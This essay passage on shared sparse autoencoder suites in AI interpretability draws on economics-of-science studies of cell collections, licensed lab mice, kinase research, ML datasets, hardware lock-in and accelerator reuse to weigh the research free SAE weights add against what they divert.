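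The last two objections directly affect discovery, because they make it risky to treat an SAE as an inventory of what a model has learned. Potts works on a rival family of methods, which test hypotheses by swapping parts of a model's activations between prompts, so he isn't neutral. But he is also frank about the weaknesses of those methods, including that they can find apparent structure in random networks.

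Any overcorrection is probably confined to the community that had been most enthusiastic. LessWrong posts about SAEs fell by about 70%, while academic papers about them and downloads of SAELens kept growing. Someone in Garriga-Alonso's circle could see people abandoning SAEs while a university researcher saw the opposite. Potts thinks the field should have spread its effort across several methods from the start. Spreading effort this way would leave room for the small experiments Garriga-Alonso proposes and make the next change of opinion less disruptive.

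## What other sciences show about shared research tools

Biologists were sharing cells, mice and chemicals long before anyone shared SAEs, so economists have had time to measure how much more research gets done when access is easier. Others have looked at how good tools narrow what people study.

### Why shared tools are scarce

A public good is something that many people can use at once without using it up, and that nobody is kept from using. SAE weights fit this description well, but somebody has to pay to train them. Suppose 500 university groups would each gain $2,000 worth of research from a suite that costs $500,000, roughly the earlier estimate of Gemma Scope's computing bill. The suite would be worth twice its cost, but a group that paid for it alone would get only $2,000 worth of research in return, so each group does better to wait for somebody else to pay.

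*Climbing Atop the Shoulders of Giants* (Furman and Stern, 2010) describes a similar problem with checking and storing biological materials. All scientists benefit when someone does this work, but no individual researcher has much reason to do it. Walter Nelson-Rees and his collaborators found that HeLa, an unusually vigorous line of human cancer cells, had contaminated dozens of other cell lines widely used in the 1970s. This cast doubt on decades of cancer research. Commercial suppliers don't solve the problem, because they mostly stock materials that are cheap to store and sell quickly.

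Paying for a central collection doesn't guarantee that researchers will contribute to it. *A Penny for your Quotes* (Furman and Stern, 2007) points out that scientists who keep control of a material can ask for co-authorship in return for a sample. If they deposit it, they may get more citations but lose that bargaining power.

Governments pay for many biological collections, whereas companies built three of the four large SAE suites. A company that wants a tool for its own research can give away copies at little extra cost, but this solves the supply problem only for methods that large companies already want to use.

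### What easier access adds

Simply comparing materials inside and outside a central collection would exaggerate the collection's benefit, because collections tend to acquire materials that are already important. Furman and Stern avoided this problem by studying materials that moved for reasons unrelated to their importance. In the early 1980s, funding pressures led the Salk Institute and the Sloan-Kettering cancer centre to hand over collections of cells to the American Type Culture Collection, the world's largest biological resource centre. Another collection followed in the 1990s when its keeper changed jobs.

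The researchers tracked citations to 108 articles linked to these materials and to 108 similar articles from the same journals. The linked articles had about twice as many citations as the controls even without the effect of the move. The move raised citations by a further 57% to 135%, depending on the statistical model. The increase was about 40% soon afterwards and over 125% ten years later, although some of that growth may have occurred because these articles would have kept attracting citations for unusually long anyway. Related articles by the same scientists also gained citations, which suggests that people were doing more research and not just citing a different paper.

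According to MIT News' *How research goes viral*, citations rose more for articles in less prominent journals (116%) than for those in leading ones (70%). Furman and Stern think the centre's checks on its materials mattered more when the journal's reputation gave readers less assurance.

In their 2007 presentation, Furman and Stern also roughly estimated the value for money of deposits. A deposit cost about $10,000 and brought 8 to 37 extra citations over five years, or about $270 to $1,240 per citation. University biology departments spent at least $2,400 per citation on ordinary research. Furman and Stern estimated that deposits were 3 to 10 times as cost-effective, though these figures give only about 2 to 9 times.

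An SAE suite probably has a smaller effect than this. A group that can't get a particular tumour's cells may have no substitute, but a group without an SAE can train one for a single layer for about $1,000. The cell collection also checks what it distributes, while nobody certifies that a latent's label is accurate. An effect that builds over ten years also matters little for a suite whose model is soon replaced. The one clear advantage of SAEs is that copies are free, whereas the materials in the study cost $223 on average.

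Citations also measure use, not progress. Contaminated cell lines supported many published studies before anyone noticed the contamination, and a faulty dictionary could do the same.

*Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2008) bears more closely on how free access affects the variety of research. It covers two kinds of genetically engineered laboratory mice whose patents the chemical company DuPont controlled. Cre-lox mice let researchers switch off a gene in chosen tissues, and Oncomice carry a gene that makes them prone to cancer. DuPont's licences required academics to report their progress every year and gave the company a claim on revenue from later products. Making a new mouse instead took at least 18 months and might still infringe the patents. In 1998 and 1999, DuPont reached agreements with the US National Institutes of Health that removed these conditions for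 academic research.

The study followed citations to 2,223 articles that introduced new mice. Most of the mice were of types without such restrictions, so they served as controls. In the 2008 draft, citations to the affected articles rose by 21% after the agreements. The number of citing papers with at least one keyword new to research on that mouse rose by 25%, while the number with only familiar keywords didn't rise detectably. Citations from authors and journals that had not cited the mouse before also rose by similar amounts.

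Easier access clearly seems to have increased the amount of research, but it is less certain that it made the research more varied. Lecture slides by Aghion (2016), in *Économie de la science*, give revised increases of 30% for all citations and 26% for those with new keywords. In a stricter test that allows the affected mice to follow their own trend, the immediate jump falls to about 15% overall and 13% for papers with new keywords, and the second figure could be due to chance. Citations then grew about 5 percentage points a year faster than before, but the increase was nearly as large for papers with familiar keywords as for those with new ones.

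The published version of *Of Mice and Academics* (Aghion, Murray and colleagues, 2016) still concludes that openness encouraged new researchers and more diverse work. It also finds that openness didn't reduce the creation of new engineered mice, so free access doesn't seem to have discouraged toolmakers by taking away their reward.

In the 2008 draft, the effects differed between the two kinds of mice. Academics had found Cre-lox mice very hard to get, and after the agreement citations rose by 78% in basic research journals and fell by 21% in applied journals. Oncomice had been easier to get but legally risky to use for applied work, and almost all of their gain was in applied journals. SAEs are more like Cre-lox mice, since the obstacle is the effort of making them, not a legal threat. Free weights should therefore mainly encourage exploratory work, particularly on projects that need every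 layer. But the sample included only 52 Cre-lox mice, so even this comparison is uncertain.

Murray and colleagues measured variety only among papers that cited the mice, so a scientist who gave up a better experiment on cultured cells to work with a newly available mouse would count as a gain. To find out whether free tools draw people away from other work, we need studies that also look at what researchers neglect.

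### How good tools narrow a field

The human genome gave biologists a nearly complete list of proteins to study, but they mostly kept studying the ones they already knew. In *The human genome and drug discovery after a decade* (2011), Isserlin, Bader and colleagues counted citations to the 518 human protein kinases, enzymes that control many processes in cells. The 50 most popular kinases drew 84% of the citations up to 2002, when a paper mapping the whole family came out. The same 50 drew 77% from 2003 to 2008 and 74% in 2009, when the 300 least popular drew only 5%. Aled Edwards, one of the researchers, also made this argument in "Too many roads not taken" (*Nature*, 2011).

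Habit and cautious grant reviewers could explain much of this, so the researchers looked for the effect of tools in another family, the 48 nuclear receptors, which switch genes on and off in response to hormones and similar molecules. Scientists discovered about 30 of them around the same time in the 1990s. Drug companies then tried to make chemicals that would activate or block each one, but succeeded with only some. By 2009, anyone could buy a good chemical tool for each of the 19 most cited receptors, but for only 2 of the other 29. Chemicals that worked poorly in cells or weren't for sale seemed to make little difference.

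This is suggestive because the companies had tried to make tools for the whole family, and citations tended to rise after a tool came out. But Isserlin and colleagues admit that they can't separate cause from correlation. Some receptors were already popular before 1995, and there are marketed drugs for the six most cited. Evidence linking a protein to disease can also draw researchers to it when good tools are lacking. Three neglected kinases became popular once geneticists linked them to disease, and citations to ion channels, which had few good tools, mostly followed such links.

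The parallel with SAEs is closest in the choice of models, since models, like proteins, are what researchers study, and SAEs are tools for studying them. Researchers who build their experiments on Gemma 2 because it has a suite of SAEs are like biologists who choose a receptor because they can buy a chemical for studying it. This narrowing should fade faster in AI, because language models are soon out of date, while a kinase studied in 1990 is just as relevant to medicine today.

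Isserlin and colleagues recommend making good tools for every human protein, so that researchers no longer favour the few that are convenient to study. Edwards told The Scientist that this is hard to fund because a tool for an unstudied protein has no commercial value, and scientists usually justify a project by the protein's importance, which nobody can show without studying it. Shared datasets for linear probes could run into the same circular problem. A funder will want evidence that researchers need labelled examples of a concept, but few people will have worked on a concept that has none.

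In machine learning, datasets are probably the closest equivalent to SAE suites, because they too can be copied for free. In *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021) used data from the website Papers With Code to analyse how researchers used datasets from 2015 to 2020. They measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if the papers on a task use all its datasets equally and 1 if they all use the same one. After allowing for the size and age of each task, they found that the coefficient rose by 0.113 over the period. By 2020 the median was 0.60, which is what a task would score if its papers used five datasets 60, 15, 15, 5 and 5 times.

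Koch and colleagues also found that in most tasks, the majority of papers used datasets made for another task, although researchers in most tasks had created more datasets than they had borrowed. ImageNet began as a test of recognising and locating objects, but researchers now regularly use it for generating images. Familiar datasets make it easier to compare results and persuade reviewers. Some reuse has little to do with a dataset's subject. *Data and its (dis)contents* (2020) discusses diabetes records from the Pima people, a Native American community. Researchers have used these records thousands of times as a practice exercise in classification.

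These figures show that convenience and familiarity can attract researchers to a tool even when nobody is trying to justify its cost. They don't show that the borrowed datasets were worse than the alternatives. ImageNet spread to new tasks after succeeding at its original one, whereas SAEs had disappointed many of their users. Datasets also outlast models, so they can dominate a field for much longer than SAE weights can.

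Computer chips are the most expensive tools in AI research. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) argues that research ideas often win because they suit the available hardware and software rather than because they are better. Her main example is the neural network. Researchers had most of the necessary algorithms by the end of the 1980s, but neural networks were widely accepted only decades later because ordinary processors were badly suited to the calculations. The main AI languages of the time, LISP and Prolog, were also a poor fit because they were designed for logic.

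Hooker writes that machine learning researchers came to treat hardware as a "sunk cost to work around", by which she means something they couldn't influence. That was reasonable for any one researcher, since developing a new chip costs $30–80 million and takes two to three years. But it delayed good ideas until suitable hardware existed. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) calls the effect double-edged, because focusing on ideas that suit current hardware also speeds up progress on them.

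Hooker's essay is a historical argument and doesn't measure the effect. She acknowledges that it is hard to know whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware. The lock-in should also be much weaker for SAEs, because probes, prompts and SAEs all run on the same chips. A researcher who switches has to learn different software and perhaps collect some data, which takes days or weeks rather than years. SAELens is more like LISP than a chip, because it makes some projects easier to start without making others impractical.

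### When costly equipment finds a new purpose

New uses for a shared research tool can be legitimate. In the late 1960s, biologists found a heat-loving bacterium in a Yellowstone hot spring and deposited it in the American Type Culture Collection, though it had no obvious practical value. More than 15 years later, Kary Mullis used it in developing the polymerase chain reaction, the standard way to copy DNA. The National Academies' *Biological Collections* (2020) notes that such collections gain value as new methods make unforeseen uses possible. Storing a bacterium costs little, so a collection can keep it without a known use, but expensive equipment needs a better justification.

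Graphics chips are Hooker's example of successful reuse. Engineers designed them for video games and animation, but in the 2000s researchers found that they also suited neural network calculations. In 2012, a Google project used 16,000 processor cores to learn to recognise cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two processor cores and four graphics chips. The researchers who adopted these chips already had a problem to solve and did not need to justify what the makers had spent. Gamers were also paying for better chips, whereas most of the machines designed specifically for AI in the 1980s and 1990s failed for lack of customers.

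The particle accelerator at SLAC, a US government laboratory in California, is a more deliberate case of reuse. The two-mile-long accelerator opened in 1966 for particle physics and helped provide the first direct evidence of quarks. Since 2009, its last third has powered an X-ray laser. Magnets shake the electrons from side to side, making them give off X-ray pulses short enough to capture atoms moving during a chemical reaction.

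The conversion served chemists, biologists and materials scientists, most of whom had no stake in the original experiments. It also needed about $400 million of new money from the US Department of Energy, so supporters couldn't argue that it would be free because the accelerator already existed. An outside panel reviewed the scientific case before construction began. The old accelerator still mattered because it reduced the cost of the new project. The accelerator had also done well at its original job, so nobody needed the laser to restore its reputation.

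SAEs meet some of these conditions. Social scientists who use them to generate hypotheses are a separate group of users, but they usually train their own, so they reuse the idea rather than the equipment. Gemma Scope 2 had plenty of new money but no published outside review of whether SAEs were the best use of it. A formal review panel would be excessive for a single SAE but reasonable for a suite of that size. Reviewers could ask for a comparison with other methods on tasks chosen by people who didn't build the suite.

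### Extra research and diverted research

The mouse study gives a rough idea of how much research free access might add, but not of how much research free SAEs divert from better methods. A simple calculation shows how large that diversion would have to be to cancel the benefit. Suppose that without a free suite, researchers would carry out 100 projects using the best alternative to SAEs, each worth 1 unit. The suite adds 25 projects, in line with the 21% to 30% increase for mice, and leads some of the original 100 to switch to SAEs. The calculation ignores the cost of the suite.

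| Value of an SAE project | Value of 25 extra projects | Loss from each switch | Switches that cancel the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 22.5 | 0.1 | 225 |
| 0.8 | 20 | 0.2 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 12.5 | 0.5 | 25 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 0.8 | about 6 |

If SAEs are nearly as good as the alternative, free weights do more good than harm even if everyone switches, but if SAEs are half as good, the benefit disappears once a quarter of the researchers switch. Diversion is therefore a minor worry in analysing large collections of text, where SAEs have been competitive, and a more serious one in auditing, where they have added little. An increase of 25% may also be too high for SAEs, which are much easier to make than mice. With only 10 extra projects at a value of 0.5, 10 switches would cancel the gain.

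Nobody seems to have counted the switches between methods, but the mouse study's design could be adapted to count them. Researchers could record which interpretability methods people used on Gemma 3 before and after its suite came out in December 2025, and compare the change with that for similar open models that had no suite. The number of SAE papers on Gemma 3 should rise whether free weights mainly add research or mainly divert it, but papers using probes and other methods should show a relative fall of about the same size only if the weights mainly divert it.
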